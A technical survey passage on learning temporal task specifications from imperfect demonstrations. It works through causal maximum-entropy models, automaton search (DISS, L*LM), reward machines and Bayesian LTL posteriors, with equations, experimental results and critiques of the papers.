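$$V_\theta(\xi_t) = \begin{cases} \theta\,\varphi(\xi_t) & \text{if } t = \tau \\[2pt] \ln \sum_a e^{Q_\theta(a, \xi_t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

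$$\pi_\theta(a \mid \xi_t) = e^{\,Q_\theta(a, \xi_t) - V_\theta(\xi_t)}$$

This procedure is a *soft Bellman backup*. The ordinary Bellman backup, which computes the best possible policy, takes the maximum over actions where this one takes $\ln \sum e^{Q}$. The paper calls that expression "softmax", a name that machine learning more often gives to the resulting probabilities. Where the world decides what happens next, the backup takes a plain average over the outcomes. (The paper's prose swaps the two operations at one point, but its equations have them right.)

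In the game, A has value $\theta$ and B has value $\theta/2$, so B's probability is $1/(1 + e^{\theta/2})$. This goes to zero as $\theta$ grows and is below 1 percent at $\theta = 10$.

Values are assigned to histories rather than to tiles alone because a tile next to a recharge point has a higher value when the robot is dry than when it is wet.

As a side effect, the entropy term makes the modelled demonstrator prefer situations with many ways to succeed. Suppose that with one move to go, three of the four moves succeed from one tile and only one succeeds from another. A perfect player has no reason to prefer either tile. In the model, the tiles have values $\ln(3e^\theta + 1)$ and $\ln(e^\theta + 3)$ respectively, and when $\theta$ is large the demonstrator heads for the first tile about three times as often as the second. This preference is reasonable for somebody whose hand might slip,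 but it is an assumption about people that comes from the maximum-entropy principle rather than from evidence in the demonstrations.

### Fitting the rationality coefficient

$\theta$ is the rationality coefficient. When $\theta$ is zero, the success rate equals the chance rate. As $\theta$ grows, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum, and the success rate approaches the highest rate any policy can reach.

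Between these extremes, the success rate never falls as $\theta$ rises. The starting value $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the maximum, over all policies, of the causal entropy plus $\theta$ times the success rate. For any one policy, this sum is a straight line in $\theta$ with the success rate as its slope. The maximum of these lines is convex, so its slope, which is the success rate of the maximizing policy, never falls.

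A learner can therefore find $\theta$ by binary search, halving the remaining range with each try. For a target success rate of 90 percent in the game, it might start with the range from 0 to 8 and try the midpoint. At $\theta = 4$ the demonstrator succeeds 94 percent of the time, so the answer lies below 4. The rate is 87 percent at 2, 91 percent at 3 and 89 percent at 2.5, and the search converges to 2.77.

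Some target success rates have no matching finite $\theta$. If B were the only action, the success rate would be one half for every $\theta$. Even with both actions available, a target of 100 percent needs an infinite $\theta$, because any finite value leaves some probability on B. These limits come up again in the experiments, since a small set of demonstrations can easily have five successes out of five.

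### Taking luck out of the score

Under this model the probability of a demonstration is

$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, M) = \prod_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \xi_t)$$

The transition probabilities $\delta$ are the same for every formula, so they cancel when a learner compares candidates, leaving only the probabilities of the chosen moves. Rearranging the backup shows what those moves contribute:

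$$\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \xi_t) = \theta\,\varphi(\xi) - V_\theta(s_0) - \sum_t L_t, \qquad L_t = V_\theta(\xi_{t+1}) - Q_\theta(a_t, \xi_t)$$

The term $L_t$ measures luck. It is positive when chance left the demonstrator better off than expected from the move, and negative when chance left them worse off. The score corrects the outcome for luck by subtracting good luck and adding back bad luck.

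If moves always work, every $L_t$ is zero and the probability of a trace is $e^{\theta\varphi(\xi)}$ divided by a constant. This is the 2018 model with $\theta$ in place of $\lambda$. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte treats maximum entropy as the special case where the two principles approximately coincide, and he gives deterministic dynamics as the example.

When the success rate in the game is 0.9, a player who chooses B gets the same score whether the coin flip is lucky or unlucky, because the choice had probability 0.2 either way. The 2018 model assigns the lucky trace three times the probability of the unlucky one.

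Luck averages out to zero whatever the demonstrator does, because $Q$ is by definition the average of $V$ over what might happen next. The average log probability of the moves is therefore $\theta p - V_\theta(s_0)$ for every demonstrator with success rate $p$. Any other way of predicting would do worse on the demonstrator who follows $\pi_\theta$. The principle thus minimises the worst-case number of bits needed to describe what the demonstrator does, which is Vazquez-Chanlatte's reason for using it. He does not claim that people really choose this way. The worst-case guarantee holds only if the learner assumes the right success rate and the right dynamics.

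### Whether the size of the reward matters

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remark that the rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure could be replaced by almost any two numbers without changing the policy, as long as they are not both zero. They argue that with reward $a$ for success and $b$ for failure, the average reward is $ap + b(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so matching the average reward is the same as matching the success rate.

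The stated condition is too weak because the rewards for success and failure must also differ. If both are 5, the average reward is 5 at every success rate, so the demonstrator has no reason to try.

When they do, the remark is correct. The final value of a trace is $\theta' b$ plus $\theta'(a-b)\varphi(\xi)$, where $\theta'$ is the new coefficient. Neither the soft maximum nor the average changes the constant $\theta' b$, so it cancels in $Q - V$. The policy is therefore the same whenever $\theta'(a - b) = \theta$. In the game, suppose success is worth 10 and failure 5. The search then returns $\theta' = 0.55$ instead of 2.77, A is worth 5.55, B is worth 4.16, and the demonstrator chooses B 20 percent of the time, as before. If failure is worth more than success, the coefficient has to be negative.

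The invariance depends on refitting the coefficient whenever the rewards change, because a learner that kept the old coefficient would predict different behaviour. The invariance also holds only for rewards with two values, so it does not apply to a demonstrator who considers some failures worse than others.

### Merging histories

Running the backup directly requires a tree with a leaf for every possible history, which is about a billion leaves on the recharge board. The binary search goes through the whole tree for each value of $\theta$ it tries, and the learner needs a new tree for each candidate formula.

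Most of the branches are duplicates. Two robots that are on the same tile at the same step, both wet and not yet recharged, have the same possible futures regardless of how they got there. A robot that has touched lava has failed, and nothing it does afterwards changes that. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia exploit both kinds of repetition with a binary decision diagram.

To build the diagram they first describe the world in bits. Two bits choose one of the four moves, and five fair coin tosses decide whether the robot slips, since all five come up tails one time in 32. Ten steps of seven bits each make 70 bits, and satisfying the formula becomes a yes-or-no question about those 70 bits. The diagram tests them one at a time and shrinks by two rules:

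- If both values of a bit lead to the same place, drop the test.
- If two parts of the diagram are identical, keep one copy.

Two histories end up at the same node when no sequence of later bits could lead one to "yes" and the other to "no". The nodes therefore keep the distinctions a learner would have to remember, including wetness, so nobody has to work out by hand that a "wet" flag is needed.

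The order of the bits has to follow time. The 2018 search also used decision diagrams, but only to count the assignments that lead to "yes", and a count comes out the same in any order. The backup takes a soft maximum over the robot's bits and an average over the coins, and swapping those operations changes the answer. Splitting one choice among four moves into two bits does no harm, because

$$\ln(e^{w} + e^{x} + e^{y} + e^{z}) = \ln\!\big(e^{\ln(e^{w}+e^{x})} + e^{\ln(e^{y}+e^{z})}\big)$$

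Averages over fair coins split in the same way.

Dropping a test of one of the robot's bits changes the computed value, because the entropy term counts the robot's choice even when it makes no difference. If both outcomes have value $\alpha$, the soft maximum used for the robot's choices gives $\alpha + \ln 2$, whereas the average used for coin flips gives $\alpha$. A learner that skips $k$ of the robot's bits must therefore add $k \ln 2$ to the value, but it needs no correction for skipped coins.

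A two-step task shows why the correction is needed. At each step the robot goes left or right. Going left at the start leads into lava, so the next move is irrelevant and the diagram drops it. Going right leads to a second choice, where one move succeeds and the other fails. When $\theta$ is zero the robot moves at random, so the probability of going left at the start should be one half. The value of going right is $\ln(1+1) = \ln 2$. With the correction, the value of going left is also $\ln 2$, and the probability is one half. Without it, the value of going left is 0 and the probability is one third.

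The diagram takes coin tosses as input, but a demonstration records only tiles and moves, so a satisfiability solver finds tosses that would explain each recorded change of tile. Building the diagram from the full tree would save nothing, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead make small diagrams for the dynamics and the formula and combine them, which takes polynomial time.

They also prove a limit on the size of the result. A node stands for everything about the past that can still affect the verdict, and this is at most the current tile, the state of a *monitor* (a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the formula), and the current step's move and coins. With $S_\varphi$ for the set of monitor states and $q$ for the number of coins per step, the diagram $\mathcal{B}$ satisfies

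$$|\mathcal{B}| \;\le\; \underbrace{\tau\,(\log_2|A| + q)}_{\text{number of bits}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{2^q\,|A|\,|S|\,|S_\varphi|}_{\text{nodes per bit}}$$

Doubling the number of steps doubles this bound but squares the number of leaves in the tree. For the recharge board, the bound is 573,440 times the number of monitor states, but the actual diagrams have fewer than 2,000 nodes.

The bound does not remove the curse of history in every case, because a formula that depends on every detail of the past needs a monitor as large as the tree. Each extra coin also doubles the number of nodes per bit, so fine-grained slip probabilities need many more nodes. A finite number of fair coins cannot produce a probability such as one third exactly, so the learner has to approximate it. In their slides, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that over a finite horizon the model is robust to small errors in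 the dynamics.

The same diagrams can handle attempts of varying length. If an attempt ends with probability $\gamma$ at each step, the chance that it is still going after $\tau$ steps is $(1-\gamma)^\tau$, and the learner can stop once this is negligible. The paper's formula for where to stop is wrong, since it gives a negative number. The correct number of steps for a tolerance $\epsilon$ is $\ln \epsilon / \ln(1-\gamma)$, or 44 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

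### Six demonstrations of the recharge task

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the model on the full recharge task, with ten steps and a 1-in-32 chance of slipping left. The learner received six unlabeled demonstrations, including the one in which repeated slips kept the robot from drying off in time. For each candidate, the researchers fitted the coefficient to the fraction of demonstrations that satisfied the candidate. They then reported how much more or less probable the candidate made the demonstrations than "true", which corresponds to random moves, did.

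The table's first column of scores is from the 2020 paper, and the second is from the 2019 preprint, which assumed a success rate of 0.9 for every formula. The preprint reports negative log likelihoods, converted here to the scale of the first column.

| Formula | Log likelihood relative to "true" (2020) | Same, with rate fixed at 0.9 (2019) | Diagram nodes (2020) | Build time (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
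| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 s |
| Avoid lava | −22 | −8 | 1,797 | 1.5 s |
| Recharge | 5 | 1 | 1,628 | 1.2 s |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | −35 | 850 | 1.6 s |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 20 | 523 | 1.9 s |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | −9 | 1,913 | 1.5 s |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 | 0 | 1,842 | 2 s |
| All three (the true task) | 27 | 19 | 577 | 1.6 s |

In the 2020 results, the true task scores clearly higher than any other despite the failed attempt. Its log score is 12 higher than the runner-up's, which means odds of about 160,000 to one if the logarithms are natural and about 4,000 to one if they are in base 2. The table does not state the base.

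The three rules explain the demonstrations only in combination. Alone, none scores above 5, and two score worse than random moves. This is largely due to the layout of the board. The safest route from the starting tile goes through water, because a slip on the dry route can put the robot on lava. A demonstrator who wants to avoid lava therefore has a reason to get wet, and one who may not recharge while wet then has a reason to visit a brown tile. Adding the lava rule to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raises the score from 15 to 27. Without the lava rule, according to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, dry routes look more attractive than they should.

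The diagrams are small. An explicit table of every combination of step, tile, move and monitor state would have 2,560 entries for each monitor state, so even a monitor with two states would need 5,120. The largest diagram has 1,913 nodes. (The conference slides give 750 nodes for "don't recharge while wet" where the paper has 850.)

The preprint's results are much less favourable. With a fixed rate of 0.9, "avoid lava and recharge" beat the true task by one point. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia called the near tie desirable at the time, because the demonstrator satisfied the simpler formula in every demonstration. They also reported that duplicating two of those in which it dried off successfully was enough to put the true task ahead. By 2020 the simpler formula was 23 points behind.

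One likely reason is how they set the success rate. If every demonstration satisfies a formula, the fitted rate is 100 percent and the coefficient becomes as large as the search allows. The model then gives careless moves very low probability, so six demonstrations that include some poor routes would score poorly. The true task, with one failure in six, gets a lower rate and a model that gives careless moves more probability, so the failed attempt may have helped it. The diagram sizes also differ slightly between the versions, which suggests that something else changed too, so the two columns can't isolate the effect of the rate.

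The choice of candidates made the problem easier. The eight formulas are all the combinations of the three parts of the true task, so the learner never had to reject a rule that the demonstrator wasn't following. The true task is also the strictest of the eight, so a learner biased too strongly toward strict formulas would have picked it too. The 2018 experiment had 930 candidates, many of them wrong in ways this test didn't cover. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say they largely ignored prior probabilities, which they consider essential for avoiding overfitting, and they left open how a learner should generate candidates.

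The preprint also claims that the 2018 model would need many more successful demonstrations to infer this task, because it gives a low probability to so many of them entering the water. The preprint gives no numbers, and its explanation doesn't fit the 2018 formula, which raises the probability of every route that satisfies a candidate by the same factor, whether or not the route enters the water. The published paper replaced this claim with a direct comparison.

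### One failed demonstration

The learner in this comparison sees only the failed attempt from the paper's opening, in which wind blows the robot off course. The horizon is 15 steps, the slip probability is again 1/32, and both models assume a success rate of 0.9. The candidates are "avoid red", "reach yellow", both together (the actual task), and "true", which every trajectory satisfies.

Under the causal model, the attempt is more than three times as probable given the correct task as given any of the other three. With equal priors on all four, the correct task would have a posterior probability above one half after one failure. The 2018 model gives log likelihoods relative to "true" of −2.83 for "avoid red", −3.16 for "reach yellow" and −3.17 for both together. It therefore ranks the correct task last and random behaviour first.

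In the 2018 model, this order follows from how candidates are scored. When a trace violates a candidate, its probability relative to "true" is $(1-p)/(1-q)$, where $p$ is the assumed success rate and $q$ the chance rate. With $p$ fixed at 0.9, only $q$ varies, and a stricter formula has a lower $q$ and so a lower score. "Avoid red and reach yellow" is at least as strict as either of its parts, so no single trace that violates all three formulas could make it the favourite. The reported numbers fit this expression if they are base-2 logarithms and the chance rates are about 29, 11 and 10 percent. They can't be natural logarithms, because they are below −2.30, the natural logarithm of the expression's lower bound of 0.1.

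The causal model does better because it scores the robot's moves. The robot kept trying to go where someone with this task would go, and the luck term compensates for the effect of the wind. The 2018 model scores only the outcome, which violated every formula except "true".

The result depends on assuming a success rate in advance. If Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia had fitted the rate to the data, as they did with the six demonstrations, it would have been zero for all three tasks, and the model would have described a demonstrator trying to fail. The comparison also uses only one attempt, which they drew to illustrate the problem. They don't report how often the causal model would recover the task from failures picked at random, including those in which the demonstrator chose badly.

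## Searching over automata when no list of candidates is given

Both maximum-entropy experiments gave the learner a list of candidates, but a learner facing an unfamiliar task has no such list. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), introduced by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues in 2021, does not need one. It keeps the causal-entropy likelihood but searches over finite automata instead of formulas, using the demonstrations to decide which automaton to try next.

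### Tasks as automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), written as a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \Delta, q_0, F)$, is a machine with a finite set of states $Q$. It starts in the initial state $q_0$. Each symbol in a trace comes from the set $\Sigma$ and moves the automaton to exactly one next state, given by the function $\Delta$. A trace satisfies the task if the automaton ends in one of the accepting states $F$.

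In the recharge task, the symbols are the four colours. Until the robot breaks a rule, all that matters about its past is whether it is wet and whether it has recharged. These two facts give four states, and a fifth state records failure.

| State | Red | Yellow | Blue | Brown | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (dry) | Failed | Recharged | Wet | Start | No |
| Wet | Failed | Failed | Wet | Start | No |
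| Recharged | Failed | Recharged | Recharged, wet | Recharged | Yes |
| Recharged, wet | Failed | Failed | Recharged, wet | Recharged | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

White tiles leave the state unchanged. A route that crosses blue, brown and then yellow tiles takes the automaton to "wet", back to "start" and then to "recharged", so it satisfies the task. A route that crosses brown, blue and then yellow tiles ends in "failed".

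One can translate any LTL formula over finite traces into an automaton like this, but some automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, a two-state automaton can require an even number of recharges, which no LTL formula can do. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose automata partly because their states show explicitly what a learner has to remember. However, the space of candidates is vast. With five states and four colours, there are $5^{20} \times 2^5$ ways to fill in the table, or about 3 quadrillion, and nothing limits the number of states.

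To avoid overfitting in such a space, DISS needs a strong prior. It measures the size of an automaton by the number of bits needed to write it down, most of which describe the arrows between different states. The automaton in the table has eleven of these arrows, while one for "recharge without touching lava" needs only three. The posterior is

$$\Pr(\varphi \mid X, M) \propto e^{-U(\varphi)}, \qquad U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\ln \Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)$$

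Here $h$ is the *surprise* of the demonstrations and $U$ is the *energy* of the candidate, which the search tries to minimize. The general formula has an adjustable weight on $h$, which the experiments set to 1. Each extra bit of description makes a task less probable by a factor of $e$, so the drying rule can be the more probable candidate only if it makes the demonstrations much less surprising.

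### From surprise to labelled traces

A learner can improve a reward function through small adjustments, but redirecting even one transition in an automaton may change how it classifies thousands of traces. Earlier methods therefore tried candidates one after another or mutated them at random. DISS instead looks for routes that the demonstrator didn't take and whose availability makes the demonstration surprising.

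The robot slips into water, detours to a brown tile and then heads towards yellow. Suppose that under "recharge without touching lava" the model gives the direct route to yellow a value of 10 and the detour a value of 7 (both numbers are invented). The modelled demonstrator then takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^3)$, about 5 percent, and the surprise of that choice is 3.0. If the direct route counted as a failure and had a value of 0, the probability of the detour would be 99.9 percent and its surprise almost zero. This drop in surprise suggests labelling the trace "blue, yellow" as bad.

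DISS applies this reasoning to every point in the demonstrations at once. It arranges them as a tree, in which demonstrations share a branch until they differ. For each node $k$ it computes a value $v_k$ for everything that leaves the recorded routes at that node. This is a soft maximum over the moves that the demonstrator didn't choose, or an average over the outcomes that didn't occur. The probability of the demonstrations depends on the candidate only through these values, and the slope of the surprise is

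$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial v_k} = \sum_{(i,j)} \big(p_{ik} - p_{jk}\big)$$

The sum runs over the recorded moves from a node $i$ to a node $j$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the modelled demonstrator, starting from $i$, leaves the recorded routes at $k$, by choice or by chance. The formula follows from the soft Bellman backup. The log probability of a move is the value after it minus the value before it, and raising $v_k$ by a small amount raises the value of any node $i$ by $p_{ik}$ times that amount.

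At the tile where the robot chose the detour, the slope is 0.95, the probability of the direct route. A positive slope means that the surprise falls if the alternatives get worse, so DISS takes an alternative that currently succeeds and labels it bad. The slope is negative where the wind could push the robot off the recorded route. When the robot sets off towards the brown tile, the probability of such a push is 1/32. The modelled demonstrator sets off towards that tile only 5 percent of the time, so the slope at that point is $0.05/32 - 1/32$, or about −0.03. Here the surprise falls if the outcomes after the push get better, so DISS takes a route that begins with the push and currently fails, and labels it good. This makes the detour look less risky.

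DISS picks the node at random with a strong preference for steep slopes, and samples the rest of the route from the modelled demonstrator. (The preprint's pseudocode gives steep slopes less weight, and it also reverses the test for accepting a worse candidate. The surrounding text implies the opposite in both cases.)

### From labels to an automaton

The remaining problem is to find a small automaton that accepts the good traces and rejects the bad ones. This is NP-hard in general, but satisfiability solvers handle small cases well. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) describes the usual methods, which put the labelled traces into a tree and then encode the search for the smallest automaton as a satisfiability problem. The solver looks for a way to merge the tree's nodes into a given number of states without contradicting a label.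 If it finds none, it tries again with one more state. The paper addresses a variant in which several automata must fit the traces jointly, which would suit a task made of separate rules.

An automaton can fit a few labels without capturing the task. Suppose "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" are good and "blue, yellow" is bad. Two states are enough to fit these labels. Blue moves the automaton from "dry" to "wet", brown moves it back, and "dry" is accepting. This automaton accepts the empty trace, in which the robot never moves. If the empty trace is also labeled bad, another two-state automaton fits all four labels by counting entering the water (blue) as success. The solver needs a third state only when "blue" is labeled bad too.

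DISS therefore accumulates labels over many rounds. In each round it lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the current labels, samples one with a preference for small size, computes its energy and adds one new label. A new label can lead to higher energy, because the next automaton may also classify other traces differently, so the search uses simulated annealing. It always accepts a candidate with lower energy than the current one, and accepts one whose energy is higher by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from 101 to 1 over 100 rounds. The probability of accepting a candidate whose energy is higher by 20 falls from 82 percent at the start to about two in a billion at the end. Every ten rounds the search returns to one of the best candidates so far.

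### Tests with one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on an eight-by-eight board where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In one demonstration, the robot goes straight to yellow. In the other, it slips into water and takes a detour, and the demonstration ends before it recharges.

In the first experiment, the learner received both demonstrations, the second with its ending filled in, and searched all automata over the four colours. In the second experiment, it received only the unfinished attempt and searched the automata that already require recharging and avoiding lava. The researchers removed white tiles from the labelled traces and shortened runs of one colour to a single tile, which favours automata that don't count.

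The experiments compared DISS with two other searches. One enumerated automata in order of size and could skip any that rejected the demonstrations, which DISS could not do. The other was DISS with the node chosen uniformly at random. DISS found lower-energy automata in far fewer rounds than either. In the first experiment, the energy dropped sharply at round 15, when the search reached an automaton in which the effect of touching lava is permanent. In the second, DISS needed fewer than six rounds. The runs took 542 seconds for DISS, 617 for enumeration and 764 for the random version. Most of that time went to computing how a demonstrator would behave under each new automaton.

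In both experiments, the best automata required the robot to visit brown between blue and yellow, but they differed from the true task on other traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the board and the 15-step limit. Many of the alternative automata had exactly the same energy, so the demonstrations couldn't distinguish between them.

DISS makes the same assumptions about demonstrator error as the causal model. It does not penalize bad luck, and it treats careless moves as possible but improbable. The automaton need not accept the demonstrations. But the experiments test little of this tolerance, because the robot recovers from the slip and neither demonstration violates the task. The experiments used a rationality coefficient of 10 for every candidate. Choosing the coefficient to bring the success rate as close as possible to 80 percent gave nearly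 identical results.

DISS also assumes that no two moves have the same effect. If the last move of a good demonstration has a duplicate, as when two different moves both bump into the same corner, the search may treat the duplicate as an alternative that should fail and so label the demonstration itself bad. The preprint proposes treating moves as identical until some candidate task gives them different values, but reports no experiment with this fix.

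### Reward machines and a Boltzmann demonstrator

A DFA only classifies an attempt as a success or a failure. A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs a numerical reward at each step, so it can give 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak coffee. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) combines Bayesian inference with reward machines whose transitions carry symbolic reward terms. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer the whole machine, both transitions and rewards, from the demonstrator's behaviour.

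Their demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, which is common in inverse reinforcement learning:

$$\Pr(a \mid s, \lambda, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,\lambda,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,\lambda,a',R)}}$$

Here $R$ is the machine, $\lambda$ is the sequence of labels seen so far, and $Q$ is the demonstrator's expected reward if it takes action $a$ and acts optimally from then on. The coefficient $\alpha$ serves as the rationality coefficient, and Topper and colleagues set it to 50. An action whose $Q$ is 0.1 below the best action's is then about 150 times less likely to be chosen.

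The causal demonstrator steers towards tiles that leave many ways to succeed. The Boltzmann demonstrator has no such preference, because it evaluates each move as if it will play perfectly afterwards, and one way to succeed is then enough. Its mistakes are random, and worse ones are rarer, but it doesn't account for future mistakes when planning.

To compute a machine's likelihood, the learner combines the machine with the environment, so that the state includes the robot's position and the machine's state, and solves the resulting decision problem. The prior favours machines in which most transitions give no reward and leave the machine in the same state. The learner needs the number of machine states and the possible reward values in advance.

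The search again uses simulated annealing, but without guidance from the demonstrations. Each round changes every arrow and payment with some probability, which starts at one half and shrinks until only one or two change on average. Topper and colleagues found that with $\alpha$ high enough to single out good machines, the likelihood ratios became so extreme that the prior no longer mattered. They therefore apply the temperature to the likelihood alone and accept a move from $R_1$ to $R_2$ with probability

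$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\Pr(X \mid R_2)}{\Pr(X \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{\Pr(R_2)}{\Pr(R_1)}\right)$$

They choose the final machine by the same rule at the lowest temperature, so it isn't the MAP machine of the stated posterior. In the recharge experiment that temperature is 200, so the 25,000 decisions in 1,000 episodes of 25 steps count as about 125.

They ran the method three times on each of three gridworlds, kept the highest-scoring machine, and trained an agent on it.

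| Task | Machine states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Trained agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong and weak coffee | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent beat the expert on the coffee tasks because the expert was deliberately noisy and the agent was not. The method recovered the automaton for the coffee task exactly and got one harmless transition wrong in the version with two coffees. On the recharge task, it missed the drying rule. That board has no random slips and no water on the best route, so the expert rarely got wet, and a thousand episodes contained less evidence about drying than the single detour given to DISS. The agent still scored perfectly, so measuring reward on the same board would not reveal the missing rule.

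Topper and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method "compares favorably" with one that learns only binary rewards, meaning the 2018 maximum-entropy method, but they never ran that method. They argue that it needs to know which candidates imply which others, and that checking the trillions of pairs among millions of possible machines would take weeks or months. This is a fair objection to the 2018 search, but it doesn't show which method infers tasks more accurately. They don't cite DISS, which avoids the pairwise ordering, and no experiment compares DISS with their method.

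### Adding a language model's answers

Labelled traces can come from sources other than demonstrations. *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gets some of them from a language model given a description of the task. The name refers to L∗, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by querying whether particular strings belong to a language.

Each round starts from the labels that DISS has conjectured. The learner finds the two smallest automata that fit these labels, picks a trace that only one of them accepts, and queries the language model on whether it is a positive example. The model may reason in text but must finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". An "unsure" adds no label, and the learner queries another trace. After a fixed number of queries, the learner computes the energy of the resulting automaton, and DISS adds a new label from the demonstrations.

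The experiment used the two demonstrations from the DISS tests and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The prompt stated either all three rules or only the first two, with the drying rule marked unknown. Runs allowed between 0 and 32 questions per round. With none, the method is plain DISS, which in these runs never reached an energy as low as the true automaton's before the rounds ran out. This qualifies the 2021 result, which showed only that DISS did better than its two baselines. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of labels from the demonstrations, so the language model wasn't enough by itself.

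Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly helped, since it otherwise made up answers about rules the prompt didn't cover. Asking only about traces that separate two small automata did as well as or better than the original L∗ algorithm, which asks many unimportant questions and so gives the model more chances to err. In the published version, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) add that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also gave wrong answers for simple languages. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

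The 2024 paper makes the same assumptions about the demonstrator as DISS, and explicitly allows demonstrations to violate the task or stop early. It does not model the language model's errors. The language model's answers affect which automata the search proposes, but the energy contains only the size of the automaton and the surprise of the demonstrations. If the description forbids lava and the board has none, an automaton without that rule explains the demonstrations equally well and is smaller, so it ranks higher if the search proposes it.

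*CEDAR* (2026) learns automata for skills and for constraints from a language model's judgments about traces, without a demonstration likelihood. It corrects the automata with counterexamples found when a robot executes them in simulation. Demonstrators' mistakes therefore don't affect the result, but the method also can't use their detours as evidence.

### Successors that assume success

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a vision-language model writes the candidates itself, as short Python programs. Given a scene, each program produces a task in a small fragment of LTL that can require goals, an order among them, and constraints to maintain along the way. A robot planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if that were the task, and the model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

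This method assumes that the demonstrator chooses both the plan and the motion that carries it out by a Boltzmann rule, with a separate coefficient for each. As in DISS, a detour counts as evidence only if a more direct plan was available. The score also includes a version of the size principle. If 2 percent of the otherwise plausible ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright, a demonstration with an upright mug adds $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9, to the log score of the program that requires uprightness. On a simulated tabletop and a real robot arm, Zandonati and colleagues report success rates 34 percentage points higher than those of baselines that plan with a vision-language model, given one demonstration, and 28 points higher given three.

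The two coefficients account only for inefficiency. A candidate has zero likelihood if any demonstration violates it, so one dropped mug rules out the correct program. Assuming that no demonstration violates the task is reasonable when a person records one to three demonstrations and can leave out a bad one, but not for a large set of unsorted recordings.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) makes the same assumption by defining a demonstration as a trace that the task automaton accepts. The method also needs negative examples, so the user supplies a safety formula, and every trace that violates it counts as one. The method's probabilities describe which successful routes the demonstrator prefers.

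Recent work on reward machines starts from the demonstrator's policy instead of a few attempts. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) assumes that this policy is optimal. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labelling function, so the learner must work out which features of a state matter. The paper also establishes what data is sufficient to recover the machine. DISS and the method of Topper and colleagues offer no such guarantee, but they can learn from a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

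## A Bayesian posterior over LTL formulas

The maximum-entropy learners require a model of how the world responds to actions, which somebody who films people laying a table doesn't have. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) proposed a likelihood that requires only the recorded states and the formula. Shah and colleagues posted an extended version in 2021 and published it in 2023. It adds a third synthetic task and a way to use attempts labelled as failures.

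### One template for all candidates

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so Shah and colleagues consider only those of one shape, built from patterns that Dwyer and colleagues catalogued in 1999. Some clauses name a condition that must always hold, some name a subtask that must eventually happen, and some put two subtasks in order:

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_{c \in C} G\,c \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{w \in E} \big(r_w \Rightarrow F\,d_w\big) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{(v,w) \in O} \big(r_v \Rightarrow (\neg d_w\;U\;d_v)\big)$$

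Here $d_w$ means that subtask $w$ is done, and $r_w$ means that it is required. For example, a dessert spoon has to be on the table only if the menu includes dessert. A pair $(v,w)$ in the set $O$ means that $v$ must come before $w$. No temporal operator precedes $r_w$, so only its value at the first step counts.

When four subtasks must happen in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the set $O$ contains all six pairs, including non-adjacent pairs such as (1, 3). If subtask 2 isn't required, the clause that makes 3 wait for 2 has no effect, but the pair (1, 3) still puts 1 before 3.

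The learner needs the propositions, the labelling function, the candidate conditions and subtasks, and the requirement attached to each subtask as input, and chooses only the sets $C$, $E$ and $O$.

The template can express two parts of the recharge task, "never touch red" and "eventually yellow", but not the drying rule. That rule takes effect when the robot steps in water, whereas the template fixes every requirement at the first step. The closest available clause is "no yellow until brown", which a robot would violate by staying dry and driving straight to the recharge tile. This learner therefore cannot infer the true task from any number of demonstrations.

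The prior includes each candidate condition and each candidate subtask with probability 0.8. For the orderings, Shah and colleagues compare three priors, each of which is a short program that makes random choices:

- The *single-chain* prior puts all the subtasks in one random order.
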